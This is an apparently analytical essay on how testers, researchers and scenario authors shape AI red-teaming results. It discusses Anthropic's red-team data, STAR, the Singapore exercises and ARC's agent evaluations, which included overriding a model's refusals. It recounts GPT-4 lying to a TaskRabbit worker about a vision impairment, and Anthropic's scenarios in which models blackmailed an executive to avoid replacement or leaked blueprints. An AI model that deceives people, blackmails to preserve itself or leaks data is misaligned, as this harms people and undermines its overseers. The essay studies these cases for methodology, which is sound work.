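AI researchers have started making this correction for questions rather than testers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that tests often contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage or one question in many languages. On the reading test DROP, allowing for these groups tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The same method would work for results grouped by tester,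 if each tester has an identifier.

### Why comparisons between models hold up better

A margin of 2.4 points would still be good enough for many purposes. The bigger problem with quoting 35% as the models' failure rate is that the figure depends on who the workers were and which models they attacked. Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) were on the largest prompted model, because Anthropic wanted training data from it. The workers also missed some attacks. Anthropic's staff got the RLHF model to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character, an attack that does not appear in the dataset. Nobody asked for malicious code either, although the models had been trained partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues think domain experts might have tried it.

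However, the study's main purpose was to compare models, and differences between workers affect that comparison much less. A skilled worker who attacks every model equally often raises the success rate on all of them, so the effect largely cancels out when one model's rate is subtracted from another's. But if each worker attacks only one model, a low success rate could come from either a safer model or a weaker group of attackers.

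Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, put this into a formula for medical trials that compare two groups of patients:

deff = 1 + (S − 1)ρ

S measures how much the mix of the two groups varies between hospitals. If every hospital has the same mix, S is zero and the design effect is 1 − ρ, slightly below 1, so an analysis that takes the hospitals into account gains precision. In their example with ten hospitals and ρ = 0.10, the design effect is 0.91 when the mix is similar everywhere and 4.28 when each hospital treats only one group. For Anthropic's workers, with ρ = 0.05, the design effect for a comparison of two models would be about 0.95 if every worker had attacked both models in the same proportions. It would be about 26 if each worker had attacked only one model and the two groups of workers were as unequally busy as the whole workforce.

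Random assignment helps to even out the mix of models each worker attacked, but it can't have done so completely here. Anthropic built the rejection sampling and RLHF models using data from attacks on the prompted model, so the earliest workers could not have attacked them. People who joined late or stayed longer probably attacked a different mix of models from those who left early. Those who stayed longer may also have been more practised by the time they attacked the later models.

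Ganguli and colleagues therefore checked their results with a second analysis, in an appendix, which adjusted for each worker's average ability, the automated scorer's rating of how harmful the worker's plan was, and the worker's platform. They report that their main results still held. This is good evidence that the differences between models did not arise simply because better attackers faced the weaker models. However, the appendix gives no coefficients, so readers have to trust the conclusion or repeat the analysis with the released data.

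The check also assumes that a good attacker is equally good against every model. Suppose some workers were good at blunt requests, which worked on the plain model, and others at long, misleading stories, which worked on the RLHF model. If most of the prolific workers used blunt requests, the RLHF model would look safer than it would against storytellers, and adjusting for each worker's average ability would not reveal the difference. Testing the assumption would require estimating each worker's ability separately for each type of model. The busiest workers made enough attacks for this, but the other 274, who made about 28 each, may not have.

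### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

Because workers rated their own attacks, a high success rate could come from skilled attacks or generous ratings. To check these ratings, Anthropic had reviewers from Upwork rate 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale, with three reviewers per conversation. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement using Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.32 among the three reviewers and the original worker. It rose to 0.49 when ratings of 3 and 4 counted as success and lower ratings as failure, and to 0.55 when the worker's rating was also left out. The workers seem to have judged their own attacks a little differently from the reviewers, who also disagreed among themselves.

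Some of the disagreement may come from the topics workers chose. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers review one another's conversations and found that people who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. They concluded that agreement was a poor guide to the quality of someone's work.

The choice of judge affected one of the study's best-known results, that RLHF models become harder to attack as they get larger. This trend was clear in the automated scores but not in the workers' own ratings. The automated scorer is consistent but not neutral, because Anthropic trained the RLHF models to score well on it. It was also trained on the workers' choices, so if the same few people dominated that data, its scores mostly reflect what they considered harmful. Two other results are more reliable because they appeared on both measures. Rejection sampling made models the hardest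 to attack, and prompting a model to be harmless made little difference.

Neither the workers nor the scorer could reliably judge technical answers. If a worker asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine, someone without the relevant knowledge might count a fluent but useless answer as a success. Ganguli and colleagues did not know which workers had that knowledge. They suggest bringing in specialist organisations, or letting workers mark attacks that only an expert could assess. A simple field for each worker's relevant training would also have let readers compare chemists' ratings with everyone else's.

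Anthropic collected more information about testers' experience in a later project. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says that applicants for a red-teaming programme had to state whether they were new to getting around models' safeguards, did it part-time or as a hobby, or looked for such flaws full-time. Most of those Anthropic invited had done it before. The answers were self-reported and concern skill at attacking models rather than knowledge of chemistry or weapons, but readers can at least see from them that the testers were not mostly beginners.

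### What later researchers did with the data

The worker numbers are useful only if people analyse them, and some later studies used the dataset for other purposes. Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, used it to find out which kinds of harm the automated scorer rates as worse. Their list of the fields most relevant to their work omits the worker number. *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming study from Google DeepMind, grouped Anthropic's conversations by theme to compare them with its own.

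Leaving out the worker can affect results even when the research question is not about workers. Harandizadeh and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the scorer's ratings on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the remaining 20%. They balanced the two parts by success rating or type of harm, but did not separate the conversations by worker. Someone who sent the same template hundreds of times could therefore appear in both parts, and the model would be tested partly on near-copies of conversations it was trained on. Keeping all of a worker's conversations in the same part would show how well the model predicts ratings of attacks by someone new.

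## GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In Anthropic's dataset, it is easy to tell the worker's words from the model's. It is harder to tell a researcher's work from the model's when the model acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, because the researcher may operate its tools, correct its mistakes or rewrite its output. A reader who doesn't know about the researcher's help will credit the model with all of the work. Many people made this mistake with one of the best-known stories about AI deception, in which GPT-4 told a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, that it was a person with a vision impairment.

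### The short version

The story comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks released with it in March 2023. OpenAI had given early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. The card describes one of ARC's tests in five lines. The model messages a TaskRabbit worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asks whether it is a robot. "When prompted to reason out loud", the model writes that it should not reveal that it is a robot and should make up an excuse. It tells the worker that it has trouble seeing images, and the worker provides the answer.

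These lines are accurate, but they omit everything the researcher did. Elsewhere, the card is fairly open about testers. OpenAI lists the fields of the more than 50 outside experts it engaged, notes that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and accepts that this probably influenced how they probed the model. This is in effect a positionality statement for the whole group, but it doesn't describe what one researcher did during one run. OpenAI also warns that its examples were cherry-picked and reports that ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources.

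Later accounts added new mistakes. Vice noted that the details were unclear, but its headline said GPT-4 hired the worker by pretending to be vision-impaired. Business Insider (2023) described ARC, an outside tester, as part of OpenAI. A columnist at TechCentral wrote that the bot had come up with the idea of lying "all by itself". The description of *Incident 498* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, says GPT-4 posed as a visually impaired person and contacted a worker, but doesn't mention human help.

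### Who did what

*The TaskRabbit example* gives a much fuller account and reproduces most of the transcript. It was written by ARC Evals, the ARC team that ran the test and later became METR, an independent evaluator. The agent consisted of GPT-4 and a scaffolding program that carried out the model's written commands and returned the results. The team had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked according to the model's instructions and described each web page to it in text.

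| Stage | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Set an overall goal of replicating and adapting, and the task of hiring a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee | ARC |
| Resources | Supplied a TaskRabbit login, the false name Mary Brown, and a debit card with $250 | ARC |
| Hiring | Wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker | Model, with the researcher as its browser |
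| First job | Opened the 2Captcha account | Worker |
| Obstacle | Tried to log in, met a CAPTCHA, and proposed handing it to another copy of itself | Model |
| Hint | Replaced that proposal with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs | Researcher |
| New request | Asked the worker to solve the CAPTCHA from a screenshot | Model |
| Answer | Solved it, after which the site presented another | Worker |
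| Question | Asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the customer was a robot | Worker |
| Lie | Wrote that it should hide being a robot and invent an excuse, then claimed a vision impairment | Model |
| Second answer | Solved the second CAPTCHA | Worker |
| End | Found that the CAPTCHA had timed out, and stopped the run to avoid pressing the worker further | Researcher |

The plan to hire a human was ARC's. ARC told the model in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted a 2Captcha account, and that it should hire someone to create one. The model did a good deal of the work, including wording the advertisement and reviewing the worker afterwards (five stars and a 10% tip), but it did not carry out the plan alone.

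The order of events also contradicts Vice's headline. The worker had accepted the job, opened the account and solved one CAPTCHA before asking about robots. The lie could have helped only with the second CAPTCHA, and the model never got to use the worker's solution to it. We can't know whether the worker would have solved the second CAPTCHA without the lie.

The hint mattered because it sent the model back to the worker. A second copy of GPT-4 could not have seen the image either, so the model's own proposal would probably have failed. It might then have thought of the worker without help, or it might have got stuck and never had the conversation in which it lied. ARC could have measured the hint's effect by resetting the agent to that step and running it many times with and without the hint. Outsiders can't do this now because ARC worked with pre-release versions.

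The lie itself does seem to have come from the model. The only reasoning step that ARC Evals marks as human-written is the earlier hint about who could solve the puzzle. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people, rightly concludes that nobody steered GPT-4 into lying.

But "unprompted" is accurate only for that step. ARC had already given the model a false human name, and the worker had greeted it as Mary, so an honest answer would have exposed a cover that the researchers had provided. The excuse also resembles the prompt, where the model's inability to process images was the reason it could not solve CAPTCHAs. The model recast this limitation as a person's disability. Nobody had told it to claim an impairment, and it could have avoided the question or admitted to being an AI system. The episode is therefore evidence that GPT-4 could produce a suitable lie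 when an honest answer might obstruct its task, but people had already arranged part of the deception.

### Why the researchers helped

ARC Evals explains that it let people help when the agent got stuck for reasons that seemed relatively trivial, because it wanted to explore capabilities just beyond the model's reach. This is reasonable. If an agent fails at step five of a ten-step task, the researchers learn nothing about the other five, and a slightly better model may soon get past the obstacle. However, the run can show only what the agent did after someone pointed it towards the worker, not how far it would have got without that hint.

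The team later changed its method. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, ran four agents on twelve tasks each, 48 runs in all, and did not help agents that got stuck. Overseers usually stepped in to simulate the result of an action that would affect the real world, to override a refusal, or to correct a fault in the tools. The team reports one intervention outside these categories, which also involved a CAPTCHA. An overseer ended a browsing session that had run into one, and the agent tried other approaches but did not complete the task.

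When a model refused, the overseers edited its text so it would continue. Their instructions were to change as little as possible and never to suggest a next step, which the TaskRabbit hint would have violated. The conversation with the worker would probably also have ended sooner, because experimenters had instructions to stop if an agent was about to interact with someone who had not consented. In a phishing test, for example, the target was a student who had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the agent's emails and simulated the replies.

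Overriding refusals is still a large intervention. In the phishing run that Kinniment and colleagues describe most fully, overseers did it ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. Elsewhere, the paper describes this run as having "almost no human intervention", but because it reports the count, readers can judge that description for themselves. Kinniment and colleagues also say they were testing whether the agents could do the tasks, rather than whether they were inclined to, so the run is not evidence that the model was willing to phish.

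ARC Evals was testing what GPT-4 could do, and helped it for that reason. People who cite the TaskRabbit episode often treat it as evidence of propensity, meaning how inclined a model is to do something. Measuring propensity requires a rate, which can't come from one run that OpenAI chose because it was interesting. ARC Evals does not report how many times it ran the task or how often a worker asked the agent whether it was a robot.

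### How well the record separates the authors

ARC Evals' account uses colour to show who wrote each part of the transcript. Text from the scaffolding program is grey, the model's text is black, the researcher's descriptions of web pages are brown, and the researcher's hint is red. ARC Evals also prints the model's proposal that the hint replaced. This is good practice because a reader can see what the model was about to do and how the researcher changed it. If the team had kept only the edited version, the decision to go back to the worker would look like the model's own.

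However, the colour disappears when someone copies the transcript into an article or converts it to plain text. The hint then looks like any other reasoning step unless the reader also has the explanation above it. A written label on each line would survive copying.

It can also be unclear who wrote which part of a single passage. Kinniment and colleagues give an example in which Claude, Anthropic's model, refused to look for a password on the test machine, so the experimenter began its next reply. The printed reply goes on to recommend a first step and a search command, but the example doesn't mark which words Claude wrote. If the experimenter wrote all of it, they broke the rule against suggesting next steps. If Claude wrote the ending, the edit may have been within the rules. The full transcripts mark human edits with a coloured border, so they should show who wrote the ending.

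Several things are missing from the TaskRabbit account:

- **The prompts.** ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of the prompts. It describes the opening prompt in one line and prints the task that followed, but a reader can't be sure that the printed task is word for word.
- **Parts of the run.** ARC Evals summarises some stretches of the run, including the choice of worker.
- **Smaller kinds of help.** The researcher was "fairly forgiving" when the model's browser commands were ambiguous, but the account does not list the occasions.
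- **The researcher's expectations.** ARC Evals gives its general reason for helping, but not what this researcher thought would happen after the hint.

The first gap matters most, because an instruction to hide being an AI would change the meaning of the lie. Kinniment and colleagues provide indirect evidence by printing the full prompt for a later agent, whose scaffolding resembles the first one the team built for early GPT-4. The prompt sets the goal of gaining and keeping control of as many resources as possible. It also encourages the model to delegate work to copies of itself, which may explain the proposal that the researcher replaced. It contains no instruction to lie or pose as a human. Although the TaskRabbit run used a different prompt, this makes it less likely that the run included a hidden instruction to do so.

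A reflexive memo of two or three sentences could have explained why the researcher gave the hint. The researcher may have wanted only to get past a login page, in which case the worker's question came as a surprise. But if the researcher hoped to see how the model would handle a suspicious human, the hint was part of an attempt to draw out deception, and readers should know that.

### A transcript that readers did not find

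Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) use the episode as an example in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a wider critique of research on AI scheming. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Correcting the popular story, they write that the researcher, not the model, suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. The transcript supports both corrections. But they also write that the prompts and transcript "are not publicly available", so that nobody can tell what hints the researcher may have given to encourage the lie.

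They are wrong about the transcript. ARC Evals linked to its account when it announced the study by Kinniment and colleagues, well before 2025. They are partly right about the prompts, given the redactions. The transcript contains one hint, which did not encourage the lie. The summarised passages and withheld wording leave some doubt, but much less than their sentence implies.

Summerfield and colleagues' only source for this passage is a 2023 post by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether GPT-4 really hired a worker and lied to get the puzzle solved. *AI Deception* cites the same post when it says that a human evaluator gave GPT-4 hints "several times when it got stuck". ARC Evals' transcript marks only one such hint. "Several times" might include the researcher's leniency when acting as the browser, or help during the summarised passages, but this can't be confirmed from the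 transcript. Mitchell's analysis corrected the impression that GPT-4 had acted alone, but the two papers that relied on it still disagreed about the lie. The transcript could have settled most of that disagreement, in which one paper concluded that nobody had steered the model into lying and the other that nobody could know.

Specialists could easily miss it. OpenAI published the claim in the system card, while ARC Evals published the evidence later, in a separate document. The announcement that linked to this document was about different experiments, and ARC Evals noted there that the TaskRabbit run was not part of them. Someone who began with the system card, or with a news story based on it, had no link to the evidence.

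ARC Evals writes that the excerpt got more attention than it had expected, and it could hardly have prepared a full transcript for every example in advance. But OpenAI could have made the most important correction by adding a sixth line to the original summary, stating that a researcher had operated the browser and told the model that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. Anyone who copied the list would then have included the researcher's intervention.

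## Google DeepMind's STAR and the tester's background

Readers needed to know what a researcher had done to interpret the TaskRabbit run, but it is less obvious that they need to know things about a tester such as ethnicity, first language or profession. Google DeepMind designed *STAR* partly to find out whether such facts affect results. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary language model, and 286 annotators rated whether the model had broken its safety rules. The 313 participants all lived in the United States, and most did both jobs.

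### How STAR steered its testers

A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template. The instructions specified which rule the tester should try to make the model break, how aggressively to try, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. The tester had to choose a topic before starting. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, using one of four ethnic labels, one of three gender labels, or a combination such as Black women. Half of the attacks on each group were assigned to testers who belonged to it and half to testers who did not.

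Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings in writing. The annotators normally belonged to the targeted group, and medical professionals and fact-checkers rated conversations in their own fields. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then added a third rating with reasons. Google DeepMind kept all three ratings. Averaging the scores would have hidden that some disagreements came from the wording of the rules. The explanations showed that annotators differed on whether a story containing a stereotype "promotes" it.

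To compare coverage, Google DeepMind sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each of several sources into 20 clusters by subject. The largest *STAR* clusters were about gender and race bias (1,013 conversations), racism (645) and medicine (564), as the instructions intended. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who chose their own topics, most often asked for help with malicious acts (797) or for sexually explicit and other creative writing (613). But among conversations that real users had flagged as faulty, 426 were about software or image analysis, and *STAR* had none of these, perhaps partly because its testers could not upload files. Instructions like these spread attacks evenly over the area the organisers had in mind, but do not help to find failures outside it.

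Even within that area, coverage depended on recruitment. Attacks were spread fairly evenly across most groups. The exceptions were non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because Google DeepMind could not find enough participants with those backgrounds to rate the attacks.

### What STAR recorded about people

| Fact recorded | What a reader can infer from it |
|---|---|
| Assigned rule, level of aggression, use and target group | Which parts of the attack the tester did not choose |
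| Topic, fixed before the conversation | What the tester expected to work |
| Whether the tester belonged to the target group | Whether members' attacks succeeded more often |
| Whether each annotator belonged to it, with rating and reasons | Whether members judged replies differently, and why |
| Annotators' medical or fact-checking profession | Which ratings rest on professional training |
| Ethnicity, gender, age, religion and disability, as totals | Which people were scarce or missing |
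| Country of residence | Whose idea of harm the ratings reflect |
| Total hours, and pay by time | That testers had no financial reason to rush |

Recording the assigned target group also let STAR study combinations of race and gender. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, which separate results for each would not have shown.

The participant tables don't report testers' experience of attacking models, so readers cannot tell how many of the failed attacks came from beginners. Because age, religion and disability appear only as totals, readers also cannot tell whether, say, older testers got different results.

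### Background and the judgement of harm

A tester's background can change which attacks they try, and an annotator's can change which replies they count as harmful. *STAR* can separate these effects because it recorded group membership for both testers and annotators.

For hate speech, annotators from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be chance. The paper's text also gives combined figures of 45% and 30%, but the second figure is 38% or 39% in its tables. Even 39% is too low to be the combination of two rates of 41%, so the rows must cover different conversations or contain an error. The hate speech result is the most reliable, although the standard test treats every rating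 as independent and the same annotators rated many conversations.

The written explanations suggest reasons for the gap. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. People outside the group more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and were more willing to accept a disclaimer as sufficient.

Insiders are not always stricter than outsiders. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 Americans rate machine-written posts about eight groups. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity scores than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower scores to posts about Asian people. The participants rated posts, not conversations with a model, so the numbers may not apply to red-teaming. But if the direction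 of the gap varies by group, adding a fixed number of points can't correct for a missing insider.

The wording of the question also affects ratings. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people to rate AI-generated images from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe). When asked how harmful an image was to them, Black raters averaged 1.20 and white raters 0.77. When asked how harmful it might be to others, they averaged 1.35 and 1.15, a gap less than half as large. Differences between age groups were negligible on both questions. A record that includes the raters' ethnicity but not the wording of the question would omit something that affects the result about as much.

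Suvarna and colleagues treat the insiders' ratings as the correct ones, and *STAR* argues that the people affected should have priority in judging offence against their own group. Rating data cannot settle whose judgement should count, so readers who would decide differently need both sets of ratings. Informal judgements during testing also depend on who makes them. For example, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, suggests that testers ask, "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?"

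### Background and the choice of attack

*STAR* did not find that belonging to the targeted group made testers more successful. Testers in the group (insiders) got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for other testers (outsiders). For breaking at least one rule, the figures were 41% and 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, the instructions specified which group to target and how hard to push. As with NORC's interviewers, having less discretion may have reduced the differences between testers. Success rates also don't show whether insiders and outsiders elicited different stereotypes.

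Testers with more freedom seem to look for different things. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. The students submitted 26,139 harmful images from AI image generators, with the prompts that produced them. Students in Ghana objected to images of a man waving with his left hand and of Ga fishermen out fishing on a Tuesday, both of which break local taboos. Neither fits the usual categories of harm, so a tester working from a standard list would probably have missed them.

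Rastogi and colleagues compared these submissions with those from Adversarial Nibbler, an open online competition that used the same interface and drew an estimated 57% of its participants from North America. Only 83 prompts appeared in both sets. The local students' prompts covered more languages and referred more often to food, ritual and social life. But 74% of the competition's prompts contained at least one culturally specific term, compared with 58% of the students' prompts.

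It is also hard to say how much of the difference comes from background. Before they began, the students attended workshops that encouraged them to use local metaphors and symbols. Research staff then reviewed incoming prompts every week and circulated examples of good and bad ones every month. Students from anywhere might have produced more local material with that coaching. Rastogi and colleagues describe the coaching in detail, so readers can take it into account.

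They also found that much of the online material with no counterpart in their own dataset came from one person. Without submitter numbers, that person's interests would have looked like a feature of online competitions in general. However, a processing fault left 58% of the Karnataka records in their own dataset without a submitter number.

#### Language

Language can affect both which attacks testers think of and how the model responds. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, to test four models for cultural bias in English and in a regional language. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 69.4% of the 1,335 successful attacks were in regional languages. This could mean that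 the models' safeguards were weaker in those languages, or that testers wrote better attacks in a language they knew well. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced the split. If each tester had reported their fluency in both languages, analysts could have compared results among people equally fluent in both.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports early results from a later exercise on data leaks, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. One participant needed more than an hour to extract protected data in English, but got it immediately from the same app in Khmer. The overview doesn't report which language the participant tried first, and practice in one would probably help in the other.

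Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of language more directly by translating prompts that mixed English with other languages entirely into English. Mixing languages changed which prompts got through safety filters much more than how many. The filter ShieldGemma passed about 39% of the mixed prompts whose translations it flagged, but it also flagged some mixed prompts whose translations it passed. Overall, it flagged 4.9% of the mixed prompts and 5.5% of the translations. A second filter, Perspective API, flagged 20.6% and 20.9%, respectively.

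#### Expertise

The Singapore exercise also allows a rough comparison of experts with a wider group. The experts flagged 2,209 replies as biased, and trained annotators accepted 60% of them. In a later online round, 308 participants flagged 3,104 replies, and the annotators accepted 61%. The experts' submissions were therefore no more likely to pass review, but each expert submitted about 41 in half a day, while online participants submitted about ten each over twelve days. This comparison is only suggestive because the two rounds also differed in countries and languages.

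Organisers sometimes choose testers based on their earlier results. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public exercise that was open to any adult US resident and enrolled 457 people. The organisers drew the team for the next exercise from the 30 highest scorers. Describing that team only as members of the public would be accurate but would make its successful attacks look easier than they were.

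Professional training can affect red-teaming before any testing starts. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets and found that their disciplines influenced whether they approached the work as exploration or as classification. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Only two were women, the average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's red-teaming experience. These interviews show why "our expert red team" is too vague a description, though they can't measure how much background changes the results, and neither group represents the whole profession.

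### Are demographic categories the right facts?

One objection is that categories such as race and gender are crude proxies for experience. The students in Ghana knew things about local customs that most Americans don't, but they were also younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than most Ghanaians. In *PluriHarms* (2026), some traits affected people's judgements of harm only in combination with others. The reported effects were small and depended on the content of the prompt. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) gave an automated tester personas such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother. This changed the attacks, but according to the paper, the personas could be stereotypical and fell far short of real experience.

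The most relevant experience may not correspond to any standard category. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. They made 82 attempts to elicit that prejudice from AI models and judged 52 of them successful. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and asked the model to act out such a parent. A form that asked about ethnicity and gender would have recorded nothing about why he or she thought of this. (Kim and colleagues did not have outsiders attempt the same task, so the study cannot show that insiders do it better.)

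Researchers should instead ask about the experience itself, as Kim and colleagues did when they asked applicants to describe how the stereotype had affected them. For a test of medical advice, clinical training and perhaps experience of the illness would be relevant, but the tester's religion usually would not. Researchers who want to compare demographic groups do need demographic categories, but they should say in advance what they expect those categories to affect. This also limits how much personal information they collect.

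### Privacy and distress

Members of small teams are easy to re-identify. Kim and colleagues removed direct identifiers, but their paper lists the age, gender and occupation or field of study of most participants, next to the participant numbers that also label their quotations. A classmate who knew that someone had taken part might find their row. Members of large teams face the same problem if they belong to a small category. One ethnic category in *STAR* contains 0.3% of 313 people, which is one person.

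Even recording only whether a tester belonged to the target group can reveal more than intended. If the same tester number is marked as a group member in an attack on women and in another on Black people, the tester is a Black woman. Transcripts can also identify people, because testers like the tutor draw on their own lives.

Organisations can reduce these risks by merging small categories and publishing totals. They can also keep an internal record of which tester made which attack, as Anthropic could have done with its 2022 survey. Readers then have to trust the organisation's analysis unless an independent auditor can see the data, but they still learn much more than if nobody had kept the record.

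Testers may have good reasons for not wanting their names on the record. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that red-teamers, unlike content moderators, help create the disturbing material, often by playing a role. Out of context, a tester's prompts could look like sincere hatred. *STAR*'s instructions promised testers that nothing they said would "ever be attributed back" to them. But confidentiality rules can also deny testers public credit. Kennedy and colleagues thank their participants, including some who chose to remain anonymous. Projects can offer that choice and keep the list of names separate from the attacks, because readers rarely need a name to interpret a result.

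After 45 minutes of eliciting prejudice against themselves, Kim and colleagues' participants reported much more distress than before (about 1.08 standard deviations) and thought less well of their group's standing. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers. In Punjab, about 39% of the students used the counsellor Rastogi and colleagues provided. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to describe their own marginalisation can easily become transactional.

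Protecting testers can also affect the results, so the record should include the protections. Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested they were at risk. This was sensible, but it may have removed some of the people the stereotype had hurt most. They let people stop at any time with full pay, and one participant stopped ten minutes early. In a transcript, stopping because of distress can look the same as running out of ideas. A field marked "ended at the tester's request" would let analysts treat the conversation as unfinished without requiring the tester to explain.

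## Scenario authors, blackmail tests and the ape-language comparison

Google DeepMind's testers typed their own attacks, so every conversation had an obvious elicitor. In many tests of AI agents, a researcher instead writes a fictional situation in advance, with a job for the model, a set of emails and a problem, and a program runs it hundreds of times. The researcher is an elicitor too, because they decide what the model knows, what it can do and which ways out of the problem are available. The best-known example is a 2025 experiment in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to replace them.

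### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes tests of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI system that oversees a fictional company's email and can send messages without human approval. The emails reveal that the company will replace Alex later that day and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. In the main version, Anthropic gave the model the goal of serving American interests, while the fictional company was turning towards a "global perspective" and had chosen a replacement that shared it. Anthropic did not tell the model to blackmail anyone. It ran the scenario 100 times per model and used Claude Sonnet 3.7, with some simple text matching, to classify the transcripts.

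Anthropic then removed parts of the set-up to find out what caused the blackmail. In one version, the model had no assigned goal, and the replacement had the same priorities as the model. In a separate espionage scenario, the goals still conflicted, but the model was guaranteed to stay in service. The harmful act there was sending a military contractor's confidential blueprints to a rival firm. The table gives the results for nine of the 16 models.

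| Model | Blackmail, with goal conflict and threat of replacement | Blackmail, with threat only | Espionage, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
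| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

No model blackmailed anyone when the scenario contained neither a threat nor a conflict, and the only leak occurred in one run of Llama 4 Maverick. This is good evidence that the threat and the conflict caused the blackmail and leaking in these scenarios.

Small changes in wording had large effects. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the espionage scenario, and its espionage rate ranged from 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when the goal was individual autonomy. Adding a few direct instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

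### How Anthropic wrote the scenario

Anthropic openly says that it worked towards the result. Its researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. They also closed off other ways for the model to protect its goals. The emails imply that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. They did this so that any misbehaviour would fall into one category that they could count and compare across models.

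Anthropic adds that it placed the important facts close together, which may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's advice that a gun shown on stage should eventually go off. A model may have used the affair simply because the author had put it there. At least some of the press passed these warnings on. Fortune (2025), for example, reported that Anthropic had limited the models' choices.

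Anthropic had tuned the prompt on Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed in 96% of runs, so the percentages don't compare the models fairly. Anthropic accepts that similar work on another company's model might have produced a scenario in which that model misbehaved and Claude did not. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone with the shared prompt, but did so in 12% of runs after a small addition to it. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash also blackmailed in 96% of runs, although Anthropic had not tuned the prompt on it, so the scenario clearly leads to blackmail in more than the models it was built around.

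Anthropic does not report in the article how many versions it tried, how the rate changed as it removed each alternative, or how it decided to stop. It writes that models preferred ethical means when they were available, but gives no rate for a version of the scenario that offered them.

More runs can't make up for this, any more than extra interviews by a single interviewer could. The margin of error of about 4 points on the 96% figure doesn't account for how the result might have differed if someone else had written the scenario.

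### Clever Hans and Nim

Summerfield and colleagues were partly wrong about the TaskRabbit transcript, but their case against contrived scenarios is stronger. They compare research on AI scheming (the covert and strategic pursuit of unintended goals) with earlier attempts to teach apes language.

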